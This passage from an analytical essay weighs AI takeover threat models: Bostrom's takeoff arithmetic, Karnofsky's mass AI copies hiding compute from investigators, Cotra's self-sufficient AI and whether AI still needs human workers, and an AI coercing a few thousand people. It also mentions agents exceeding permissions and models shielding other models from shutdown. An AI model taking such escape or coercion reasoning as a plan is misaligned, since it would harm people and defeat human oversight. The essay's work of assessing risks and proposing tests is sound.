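Ernest Davis's objection about elephants and mice is that a much better brain need not bring much more power. A discussion question in *Superintelligence 8* raises a related doubt. Bostrom says that people came to dominate the Earth because slightly better brains let them pass on knowledge more efficiently, so perhaps the credit should go to passing on knowledge rather than to general intelligence. One participant points out that people had much the same brains 20,000 years ago but very little of the power they have now. Another replies that people with stone tools had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

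If shared knowledge is what matters, a brilliant machine working alone would be less dangerous than Bostrom suggests. It might need decades of experiments and many suppliers to turn its ideas into working reactors. But AI systems start with much of what people have written, and one copy can pass anything it learns to the others without years of schooling. Davis gives a good reason not to infer power from intelligence alone, but the elephant in his example has neither of these advantages.

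His objection is stronger for power that depends on other people's cooperation. Participants in the same discussion considered an AI that began to acquire much of the world's wealth by trading shares. One expected governments to close the stock markets before they let that happen, and to make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper. Similarly, a machine that legally owned a power station would control it only while courts, police and engineers continued to respect its ownership. A superintelligence would need to keep their support or be able to do without it.

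### What Goertzel and Agar accept

Goertzel agrees with Bostrom about much of this premise. He expects the gap between human-level AI and something far beyond it to be years, not decades. But he objects that Bostrom shows a terrible outcome to be possible and then writes as though it were likely. For example, Bostrom writes that in a fast takeoff, where superintelligence emerges within minutes, hours or days, humanity has lost before anyone notices. Goertzel points out that this assumes the new machine is hostile, and that speed alone would not make it hostile.

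In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) similarly grants that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to exterminate them, but denies that AI research is likely to produce one. He compares controlling AI to extending the range of electric cars. Nobody had solved either problem when he wrote, but he thought engineers knew roughly where the solutions would come from.

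Agar is confident partly because he thinks agency, the ability to make plans and act on them, develops by degrees. His example is Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a visit there. After the contest, its human opponents went off to do other things, and someone switched Watson off. Agar expected machines to become capable agents gradually, which would give their makers time to ensure that they were friendly.

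Agents can now plan the trip and book it, so the gap Agar described has narrowed a lot in ten years. He was right that it would close gradually, and people have had useful warnings along the way, such as when OpenAI's agents exceeded their permissions. But warnings help only if developers fix the underlying problem. If they just train agents to avoid the mistakes that people notice, they could produce a long record of improvement that looks the same as the record before a treacherous turn.

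### What a six-month lead is worth

Whether one machine could get far ahead of all the others depends on how AI progress changes once AI systems do most of the research. Bostrom uses a simple model:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The crossover point comes when the system contributes as much of the effort to improve itself as everyone outside it does.

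In one of Bostrom's examples, outside effort stays constant and at first doubles the system's capability every 18 months. Recalcitrance falls in proportion as capability rises. If I is the system's capability and c is the outside effort, the rate of improvement after the crossover is

(c + I) × I

In Bostrom's illustration, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. He notes that growth would have to slow as the system approached physical limits.

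On this curve, a short lead in time produces a very large gap in capability. When the leader is 1,000 times as capable as it was at the crossover, a rival following the same curve six months behind is only about 4 times as capable as the leader was then. A rival one month behind is about 25 times as capable.

If recalcitrance stays constant and each system doubles its capability every 18 months, a rival six months behind will have improved about 794-fold when the leader has improved 1,000-fold. The leader is always 26 per cent ahead. That lead might win it a lot of customers, but it would not let it take over the world.

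Leads of a few months are realistic. Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies and found that the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union ranged from one month to five years. The Americans had the atomic bomb to themselves for about four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom thinks they may have been able to, but only with appalling losses, and that a greater technological lead would reduce those losses.

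The economist Robin Hanson doubted in 2014 that any project would get such a lead. He argued that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many tools, so there is no one place to improve it. A project would have to improve all those tools faster than the rest of the world combined, and keep its discoveries secret so that rivals couldn't copy them. Bostrom replies that an AI would have no disgruntled employees to leak its secrets, but its human owners would still have such employees until the AI no longer needed them. He also expects governments to try to take over any project that seems close to superintelligence.

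A machine without rivals would not have to hurry. Bostrom argues that a patient singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rivals, could eventually colonise much of the universe even if it started with no more ability than present-day humanity. In that sense, how much ability a machine needs to take over depends mostly on how strong its opposition is.

### Hundreds of millions of ordinary AIs

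Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He assumes someone builds a system that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates, Karnofsky calculates that the computers that trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

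This argument is probably the best reply to anyone who expects progress to be slow, because it doesn't depend on a rapid takeoff or an invention that baffles human experts. It also partly answers Davis, because large numbers of skilled workers who cooperate closely have always been powerful.

Karnofsky recognises that people could unplug the servers, so he thinks the AIs would need somewhere safe from shutdown. They might get it through human allies, or by misleading a company about what its own computers were doing. This is the weakest part of his case, because hundreds of millions of copies would need as much electricity as the original training run, and nobody could easily hide that much. But a hidden site with 1 per cent of the hardware would still run more copies than there are people in the US armed forces. The AIs might be able to keep such a site secret, but they would have to hide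 it from investigators who had AI systems of their own.

Those other AI systems are the main obstacle. Many people expect AIs built by different companies and governments to keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the AIs all had goals unlike people's and joined forces. But such AIs would not necessarily share goals with one another. An AI that wanted to make paperclips might do better by reporting an AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi, especially if people rewarded it for doing so. Copies of a single model would cooperate much more easily, since they would probably share goals. Karnofsky's argument is therefore most worrying if most AI workers are copies of a few models.

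### How fast could a machine build?

Covering the Earth with power stations in days or weeks would require very fast construction. Suppose a machine starts with one square kilometre of solar panels and the factories that make them, and the whole complex copies itself. It would have to double about 29 times to cover the Earth's surface, which is about 510 million square kilometres. To finish in two weeks, it would have to double about every 12 hours.

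Present technology falls far short of this. A solar panel takes very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. Factories powered only by their own panels could therefore double no faster than about every eight months, even if nothing else required resources or time. At that rate, starting from one square kilometre of panels, they would need about twenty years to cover the planet. Energy from existing power stations would help at first, but would soon be a tiny part of the total.

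The best reply is that some algae run on sunlight, build copies of themselves from simple materials and double in less than a day. Physics therefore allows solar-powered growth at about the speed Bostrom needs, at least on a small scale. He assumes that a superintelligence could learn to build machines that grow as quickly and also do useful work. Nobody knows how to build such machines, though nobody has shown that they are impossible. Better reasoning would reduce the number of experiments needed but would not eliminate them, and some materials take time to test however well the test is designed.

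A superintelligence might need only a few reactors or solar farms to survive without the grid. With present methods, these would take years to build, and people would have to do much of the work. Inspectors could visit the sites. During those years, the superintelligence would have to persuade people that its plans were harmless or profitable.

### The assumptions about speed and rivalry

Bostrom's takeover scenario assumes that one system gets very far ahead before anyone can react, and that it can build things much faster than people can now. If either assumption is wrong, a machine would probably have to gain control with people's cooperation, by becoming useful enough that they gave it responsibility for more and more of the electricity supply. That slower route seems considerably more likely than conquest, and it is easier to interrupt.

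The assumption that one developer would gain a runaway lead would look false if AI systems did nearly all AI research for several years and the leading developers still had similar capabilities and remained a few months apart. Evidence that improvements were getting harder to find, even with far more AI researchers at work, would also count against it. Bostrom's model would deserve much more weight if one developer's lead grew month by month after its systems took over the research.

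Rivalry protects people only if AI systems from different developers don't cooperate against them. Researchers could test this by giving such systems both a chance to conceal one another's misconduct and a reward for reporting it. The experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown are a bad sign, although those models had no real prospect of taking over.

Construction is the easiest part to observe. If highly automated factories still took years to double their output after AI systems had redesigned them, people would have time to notice a machine building its own power supply and stop it. Utilities could also practise running their grids without AI. A utility that couldn't do this for a weekend would already have lost much of its ability to cut off an AI's power.

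## Working out what AI systems still need people for

Even if a superintelligence had its own power stations and no utility could disconnect it, the stations would still need repairs and spare parts. The fifth premise is that the machine could run and extend its physical base without human labour. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, it does this with factories that build with molecular precision. If nobody can build such factories, the premise depends on whether machines could take over a very large number of ordinary jobs.

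### From the mine to the data centre

Large AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 1.5 per cent of the global total. That is an average of 47 gigawatts, and it includes many uses besides AI.

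Most of the electricity that AI systems use comes from public grids, though some AI companies have started to generate their own. In July 2025 xAI got a permit to run 15 gas turbines, with a total capacity of 247 megawatts, at its data centre in Memphis. The turbines make xAI less dependent on the local utility, but they need regular servicing and burn gas from a pipeline that other people maintain.

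| Link in the chain | What people do there |
|---|---|
| Fuel | Drill wells, dig coal and look after pipelines |
| Generation | Inspect turbines or solar panels and replace worn parts |
| Grid | Repair lines after storms and replace failed transformers |
| Cooling | Fix pumps, change filters and treat water |
| Servers | Find and swap failed chips, cables and power units |
| Chip factories | Adjust and repair the machines, and trace defects |
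| Mines and refineries | Extract and purify quartz, copper and other materials |
| Transport | Drive, load and unload ships and lorries |

Machines already do much of the work at every link. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, though he admits he doesn't know the industry well. The people who remain handle everything else, such as fixing a machine that breaks at three in the morning, which takes someone who knows that particular machine. If he is right, the last jobs in a factory will be much harder to automate than the earlier ones were.

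The chain also has no obvious end. A cooling pump comes from a factory that needs bearings, electricity and a road, and the lorry on the road needs tyres. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A superintelligence would need a surprising amount of that economy, though not all of it. It would have no use for restaurants or shoes itself, but it would need restaurants for as long as it relied on human lorry drivers.

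### A gigawatt of sunlight

Imagine a superintelligence that owns a one-gigawatt data centre in a desert and wants to run it on sunlight alone. Because of night, cloud and low sun, solar panels in a good location produce about 25 per cent of their rated output over a year. Engineers call this the capacity factor. The data centre therefore needs

1 GW ÷ 0.25 = 4 GW of panels.

At 200 watts per square metre, the panels would cover 20 square kilometres, not counting the gaps between rows. On an average day they would generate 24 gigawatt-hours, exactly what the data centre uses, so a real site would need more panels to make up for losses and lower output in winter.

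The data centre would also need batteries, because it uses 14 gigawatt-hours in fourteen hours of darkness or weak sunlight. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts the world's battery output at about 2,000 gigawatt-hours a year, so one night's storage is less than 1 per cent of a year's output. A run of cloudy days would require several times as much storage. The project would be expensive but would not require new technology, and a superintelligence with enough money could order it.

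Chips are harder to secure than power. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the data centre has 500,000 of them. With an average life of six years, it must replace about 83,000 a year, or roughly 230 a day.

If the chips fail at a constant rate and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is

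e^(−t/6)

This gives about half after four years, 19 per cent after ten and 4 per cent after twenty. A parts embargo would therefore work against a machine that had secured its own electricity, but over years, while cutting off a grid connection works in seconds. A superintelligence could do a great deal in those years, so controlling its own electricity would be a large gain, even though it would still be far from independent.

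### Would killing everyone be suicide?

AI Impacts uses AI systems' dependence on people to argue against one picture of an AI catastrophe. In 2022 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died today, nobody would run the power stations or make new GPUs, and the AI would stop working too.

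The argument relies heavily on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and rarely write down. A few companies in different parts of the world control each step in making advanced chips, and their engineers learn much of the work from one another. Other organisations have found it hard to copy them. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

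A superintelligence might work out the missing knowledge. But AI Impacts points out that it could not be confident of this until it had tried, and that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could instead force or persuade the skilled workers to keep working until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked set of people, because the workers live in many countries and have little in common.

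The claim about visible rehearsals is the weakest part of this argument. Chip companies would pay well for an AI that could run a factory, so its rehearsals would be ordinary commercial progress. People would notice them without being alarmed, and would probably celebrate them.

The argument is also reassuring only if the AI cares whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize control. That is fair, though the group acknowledges that some people kill others and themselves. An AI might also gamble because it expects to lose everything anyway. Tarsney's model of such gambles implies that an AI that expects its developers to delete it next week might take a 5 per cent chance of surviving without people.

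One reader told AI Impacts that an AI would obviously need people for some time after a takeover, and that the interesting question is how long. The reader complained that the post lists difficulties without seriously trying to solve them from the AI's position.

### Starting again from scrap

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines that everyone is dead and that one AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots it can steer. Every chip and panel the robots find lets the AI run another copy of itself. Many houses have decent GPUs, and he thinks data centres have hundreds of millions more. Solar cells can last thirty years, and he expects GPUs to last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. The robots need not be impressive, since students have built one for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook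 a meal when a person steers it.

Byrnes accepts that the AI would take a long time to make its own chips, but he thinks it could do so with a much simpler industry than today's, which developed to make chips cheaply. For example, electron-beam lithography machines, which draw circuits with a beam of electrons, are far too slow for a commercial factory but much easier to build than the best current machines. An AI with no competitors and no deadline could fill vast warehouses with them. A critic objected that the grid would collapse within days. Once Byrnes pointed out that his AI never used the grid, the critic agreed that the AI could rebuild the supply chain, slowly and painfully.

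Suppose the AI scavenges 100 million chips and runs them all. By the formula above, the number still working would fall to 100,000 in about 41 years if the chips last six years on average, and in about 138 years if they last twenty. That gives the AI several decades to learn chipmaking, about as long as Lee thinks people might need without the specialists, so worn-out chips would not necessarily stop the AI from running.

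The first few weeks look more dangerous. Suppose each of the two robots breaks down at random about once a week, and the other needs a day on average to repair it. Eventually one will break while repairing the other, leaving neither able to make repairs. This happens after 35 days on average, or after more than eleven years if each robot runs for an average of 90 days between breakdowns. A dozen robots would also be much safer than two, provided they could find parts. Byrnes used two robots only to keep the example simple, but the calculation shows how much depends on reliability, which is hard to judge from a video of a robot cooking.

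AI Impacts is right about the present, because no current AI could count on rebuilding from scrap. One that killed everybody in 2026 would almost certainly end its own existence. But Byrnes's example shows that people could lose this protection long before machines ran the world's chip industry. An AI would need people only until it had enough robots that could repair one another, and enough chips to last while it learned to do the remaining work.

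Alexey Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* reaches a similar conclusion while assuming that nobody can build microscopic self-copying robots and that AI never becomes vastly more intelligent than people. An AI could still gain control of one country through a human leader and have robots there build more robots. Turchin thinks any AI needs infrastructure that works without people if it is to rule a world without them. An AI that ruled over people instead could leave them in their jobs.

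He calls chip factories the main difficulty and guesses that the build-up might take around a year. He also says that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the present world economy, mostly in secret. These claims don't fit together well, because a country that began with 1 per cent of the world's output and doubled it every year would need between six and seven years to reach that size, and its neighbours would probably notice how much copper it was using.

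### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a clear threshold for when AI systems would no longer need people. A population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them, would meet it if the population could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human being suddenly died. Surviving without growing would not be enough. At first the AIs might grow by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make chips from it and build new sources of electricity. They would also have to deal with unforeseen problems, such as a magnetic storm from the sun.

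By this definition, an AI that could do every job in the chain but had never been given any of them would not yet be self-sufficient. If people still built and repaired the power stations and then all died, the AI might not manage to build robots before the electricity failed. Cotra expects little time to pass between AI being able to do these jobs and actually doing them. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate, and she doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work.

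Cotra connects the term to extinction. To outlast people, an AI has to be self-sufficient before it kills the last of them. She adds that it could take over the world much earlier and keep people working for it.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence divides the approach to this point into stages, which apply to any part of the economy:

| Stage | What would happen to output if people stopped working |
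|---|---|
| Adequacy | It would fall, but not to zero |
| Parity | It would fall by less than if the AI systems stopped |
| Supremacy | It would rise |

Farming has not reached adequacy. If farmers gave up their machines and worked like medieval peasants, Cotra thinks yields would fall by well over 90 per cent. If the farmers left instead, yields would fall by 100 per cent, because no one would operate the machines. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because the work of each depends on the other. In a factory that had reached parity, output might fall by 60 per cent without people and by 80 per cent without AI. Chess programs have reached supremacy, since a human partner can only slow them down.

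Cotra applies the stages both to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything from mines to data centres. People become operationally unnecessary at about the point where AI production reaches adequacy. A data centre might run for weeks with nobody inside, and a solar farm for longer, but both would be using up spare parts that people had made. A fair test of adequacy therefore has to continue after those parts run out, even if output in the first month is excellent.

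According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Cotra's median dates are early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. The post's own medians for similar milestones are early 2031 and late 2034, though the second milestone also requires AI to be good at winning wars. Adequacy comes before parity, so Cotra's dates imply she would not be surprised by a self-sufficient AI population by about 2032.

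### Ten years or fifty

In the debate with Lee, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly the AI that controls them. Companies already build humanoid robots by the thousand, so if AI learned to control them well, many would quickly become useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heals when cut, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

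Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from the first prototype robot that matches a person to hundreds of millions of cheap, easily repaired machines. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carried lunch around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he thought they were about to be everywhere. The company is much bigger now, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why.

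The slow progress of one product is weak evidence about a technology that every manufacturer would want, and Starship had to compete with students who were willing to walk to lunch. But forecasts based on ability tend to miss Lee's point that a robot can do a job perfectly well and still lose to a cheaper combination of a simple machine and a person who fetches the parts. If that keeps happening, companies will automate 95 or 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people for the rest, so the chain will still need them.

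In response to Lee's worry about tacit knowledge, Cotra argues that companies will train AI on chip engineers' work because it is profitable, and that later systems may learn new jobs quickly enough by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first. She also thinks a much more intelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop small self-copying machines based on biology. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

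In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) estimates that AI independence is much further off. He lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive alone, including self-repair, a supply of spare parts and the ability to find raw materials. He concludes that complete independence could take more than a century at the technological level of the time, though human help could shorten this a lot. The list is more useful than the time estimate because he got his difficulty ratings by asking language models.

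Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI, and Lee agrees, though nobody has counted them. That is about 1 per cent of humanity or less, so by this estimate the great majority of people are already not needed to keep AI running. The estimate is probably too low if it leaves out the farmers, doctors and teachers those workers rely on.

The two disagree more about how far the number of people needed could fall without reaching zero. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could support an AI civilisation with only thousands of people, who would handle whatever the robots couldn't. Lee doesn't, because somebody has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine jams, somebody else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable, and neither can do the other's job in time.

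Cotra cares about the number because a few thousand people is few enough for an AI to coerce or recruit. An AI that needs thirty million workers needs the cooperation of entire industries in rival countries, while one that needs 5,000 has to win over only about one adult in a million. This would be harder if the 5,000 had to be particular specialists, but Lee thinks an AI could direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces, and that this could become possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would refuse. Most probably would, but the AI would need only a few thousand to agree.

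### What robots could do at the end of 2026

On 10 November 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot using the model picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the speed of the line.

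Whether 96 per cent is good depends on whether the robot can try again after a failure. When picking brackets, it usually can, and if it notices that it has dropped one, it succeeds within two attempts more than 99.8 per cent of the time. But when a robot replaces a part inside a chipmaking machine, any mistake will often ruin the repair. If such a repair takes twenty steps, a robot that gets each step right 96 per cent of the time finishes only 44 per cent of repairs.

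Robots' performance on other tasks is still uneven. The new model closed a toolbox lid in 93 per cent of attempts, against zero for the comparison model, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous model could unscrew a light bulb 92 per cent of the time but screw one in only 36 per cent, and a machine maintaining a power station would need to be good at both unscrewing parts and screwing them in.

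Researchers are also testing general language models as robot controllers. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave them control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten scenes with new rooms and lighting. This tests how well a model can control a body, and Cotra thinks poor control is mostly what holds robots back. Earlier that year, Anthropic had found that models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

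Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks on which at least one system succeeds 80 per cent of the time or more has risen from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. The previous rise, from 17 to 25 per cent, took a year. Language models hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

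This is good evidence for Cotra's side of the argument about brains and bodies. The robots' hands did not improve much between August and November, but better models got more out of them. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an OpenAI employee who connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt it was painting very well. If poor hardware were the main obstacle, a cheap arm should not have been able to paint that well.

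These results barely test Lee's other worry, about repairs, because nobody ran the robots for a year to see how often they broke, and simulated humanoids don't wear out. His median of fifty years does look harder to defend than it did before September, since he allowed for slow progress on control as well as on hardware.

### An industrial explosion

If robots could do every job in the chain, they could also build more robots. Economists who expect this to cause very rapid growth call it an industrial explosion. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates its speed from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that aluminium smelters use. He assumes that robots and chips replace all the workers and that the economy puts its output into building more of itself. With American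 production methods from 2017 and no new inventions, he estimates that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time.

The present economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that wear out. Once factories can make their own workers, more of the output can go into growth. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect the result.

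The start would be slower. Binder calculates that if the necessary AI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Within a few years, robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year.

Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, are more cautious about robots. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, largely for research and marketing, and that output was doubling every six months from a tiny base. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and the world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand took off at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million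 a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They leave out the effect of robots building robots, which would matter more later.

The number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. Once production is steady,

robots in use = robots made per year × average working life in years.

If factories make five million robots a year and each robot works for six years, the fleet levels off at 30 million, about enough to replace Cotra's tens of millions of people one for one. If each robot lasts three months, the same factories can sustain a fleet of only 1.25 million. The repair problem Lee raises could therefore change the size of the fleet more than going from the lowest to the highest of Denain and Rivière's production forecasts.

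Binder argues that a few jobs that machines can't do would not stop the explosion. If people still have to do one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen can move to that one, and production can grow about twentyfold before it runs short of people. This is a good answer to economists who expect slow growth. It doesn't show that AI could manage alone, because an economy that still needed people for 5 per cent of its tasks would stop if they vanished, even after growing twentyfold.

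Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, take account of this by dividing the explosion into phases. Both work at Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, as in Lee's example of the earpieces. Next come machines that can copy themselves, and then manufacturing with atomic precision. They also discuss a case for the economy eventually doubling every week. People become unnecessary to AI's operation only when the self-copying machines arrive. During the first phase, output could rise very fast while AI depended on people as much as before. Binder thinks the early boom might even draw more workers into factories, in which case AI would depend on more people.

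So rapid growth is a poor measure of independence from people. It does make later independence more likely, because a rich and growing industry would have the money and the motive to automate whatever was still slowing it down.

### Measuring the dependence

Cotra wants someone to map everything that goes into producing and running AI, record which tasks people do and which machines do, and update the record every year. This needs no new theory. The most useful result would be her measure of how many people AI would eventually stop without, and how that number changes. A fall from thirty million to ten million would matter less than a fall from 100,000 to 5,000, because a single employer or government could recruit 5,000 people.

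Lee would watch humanoid robots, especially their cost and how easily people can repair them. He expects specialised machines to keep working alongside people, so he would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people still had an essential role. If companies began buying large numbers of humanoids to replace workers entirely, he would expect AI systems to become independent of people much sooner. Cotra would count any kind of automation, as long as it kept taking over more of the chain.

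Some of this could be tested directly. The owner of a data centre with its own solar farm could lock both for a month and record every time somebody had to go in. This would test whether the machines could keep the site running, and extending it to a year would test whether they could also make repairs from a store of parts. To test manufacturing, a robot maker could publish the share of each robot's value that came from factories with no workers, and the same figure for the machines in those factories. Even if robots did all the assembly, a robot built from bought-in gears and chips would still depend on everyone who made those parts.

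It would also help to know how quickly an AI could replace the people it still needed. Engineers who know a chip factory well can stop it by staying home, but only while nobody else can do their work. A chip company could give a newcomer a camera and an earpiece, have an AI talk them through a difficult repair, and compare the result with an experienced engineer's. If the newcomer did nearly as well, the AI could rely on newcomers instead of those engineers.

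## Judging whether human work would keep its value

AI systems could still need a few thousand chip engineers and cable repairers while almost nobody else could earn a living. Most people would then be economically unnecessary, even without an AI takeover. Bostrom argues for this possibility separately from his takeover scenario, in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, which considers a world where many AI systems exist and none rules.

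Bostrom assumes light regulation, secure property rights and the fairly quick arrival of cheap digital workers, a scenario he takes mainly from Robin Hanson. He starts with it because it is the easiest to analyse with standard economics, and he doesn't call it the most likely future.

### Wages and horses

A company can run as many copies of a software worker as it has computers for. If the copies, some of them in robot bodies, can do virtually every job better and more cheaply than people, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs. Wages would then fall to that cost, which could be less than a person needs to stay alive.

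Machines have mostly raised wages so far because they made workers more productive. Bostrom replies that carriages and ploughs also made horses more useful, until cars and tractors replaced them. He writes that the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, and that many went to meatpackers.

Bostrom's figures for the decline of the US horse population need correcting. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives 26.5 million for 1915, but that includes mules. The combined total was still 7.6 million in 1950 and 4.3 million in 1955, and it fell to 3.1 million only in 1960. The decline was therefore slower than Bostrom suggests, but by 1960 the total was still down 88 per cent from 1915.

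Bostrom adds that the horse population later recovered to just under 10 million, because richer Americans took up riding. This roughly matches the American Horse Council's estimate of 9.2 million for 2003, though other surveys from around that time found far fewer. The council's 2023 survey estimated 6.7 million, according to EquiManagement's *Business Briefs*.

### Living on capital

People, unlike horses, own capital and can organise politically, and Bostrom thinks both differences matter a great deal. He takes about 70 per cent of world income to be wages and 30 per cent to be income from capital. Machines that replace workers count as capital, so almost all income would go to owners of capital, and total income would be vastly larger. Even modest savings could grow into a fortune, but many people have none. In Denmark and Sweden, Bostrom notes, 30 per cent of people report negative wealth,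 many of them young and paying off student loans.

Governments could pay everyone else a pension. Bostrom calculates that $90,000 a year for each of 7 billion people would cost $630 trillion, ten times the world's annual output when he wrote. If output kept growing at its twentieth-century rate, about nineteenfold per century, the same pension would take only 3 per cent of it after two hundred years. In Binder's industrial explosion, output would double roughly every year and reach that level in under nine years.

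The money would be easy to find, but people would depend on someone continuing to pay it. Bostrom credits Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with him, with one version of this problem. If AI systems think and act a thousand times faster than people, someone who retires for fifty years depends on the machines' political order staying stable through 50,000 years of its own history, far longer than any human legal system has lasted.

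Population growth could also use up the money. A digital mind might copy itself in minutes, and if every copy had a claim on the same fund, each share would soon be tiny. Bostrom imagines people in such a world as idle and very poor, unable to afford the medicine and technology around them. Private property would protect families who saved and had few children, though machines might invest more skilfully and come to own nearly everything. Even then, those families' income could grow if the economy grew faster than their share of it shrank.

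### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom says that people could become unneeded in a good future. He distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people no longer need to do paid work. In deep redundancy, hardly any human effort, paid or unpaid, serves a practical purpose.

The blogger Daniel S. Smith points out that Bill Gates doesn't need a job but still has to go to the gym if he wants to be fit. This is an example of shallow redundancy. If a pill kept him fitter than exercise could, he would also lose a practical reason to go to the gym and be closer to deep redundancy.

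Bostrom considers the loss of paid work a relatively superficial problem that could largely be solved by a culture that taught people to use their leisure well. He spends most of the book on deep redundancy because such a culture couldn't solve it as easily. Hobbies such as gardening and learning a language feel worthwhile partly because they produce something, and a machine could produce the same result instantly.

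A pensioner with a good income is unnecessary to any employer and may be very happy about it, so being "unnecessary" isn't always the threat that the popular summary makes it sound like. The people in *Deep Utopia* are in the pensioner's position because Bostrom assumes that they share in the wealth. In Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, the same machines do the same jobs, but Bostrom doesn't assume that everyone gets a share.

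### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists doubt that people could run out of useful work. They cite the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain by trading even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in how much of one thing they must give up to make another.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 machine parts or write 100 reports, while a person can make 1 part or write 5 reports. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one part for each report it writes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a part. The person and the AI's owner both gain if the person writes reports and trades them to the owner for, say, 0.6 parts each. In an hour, the person gets 3 parts instead of making 1, and the owner gives up 3 parts for 5 reports that the AI would have given up 5 parts to write.

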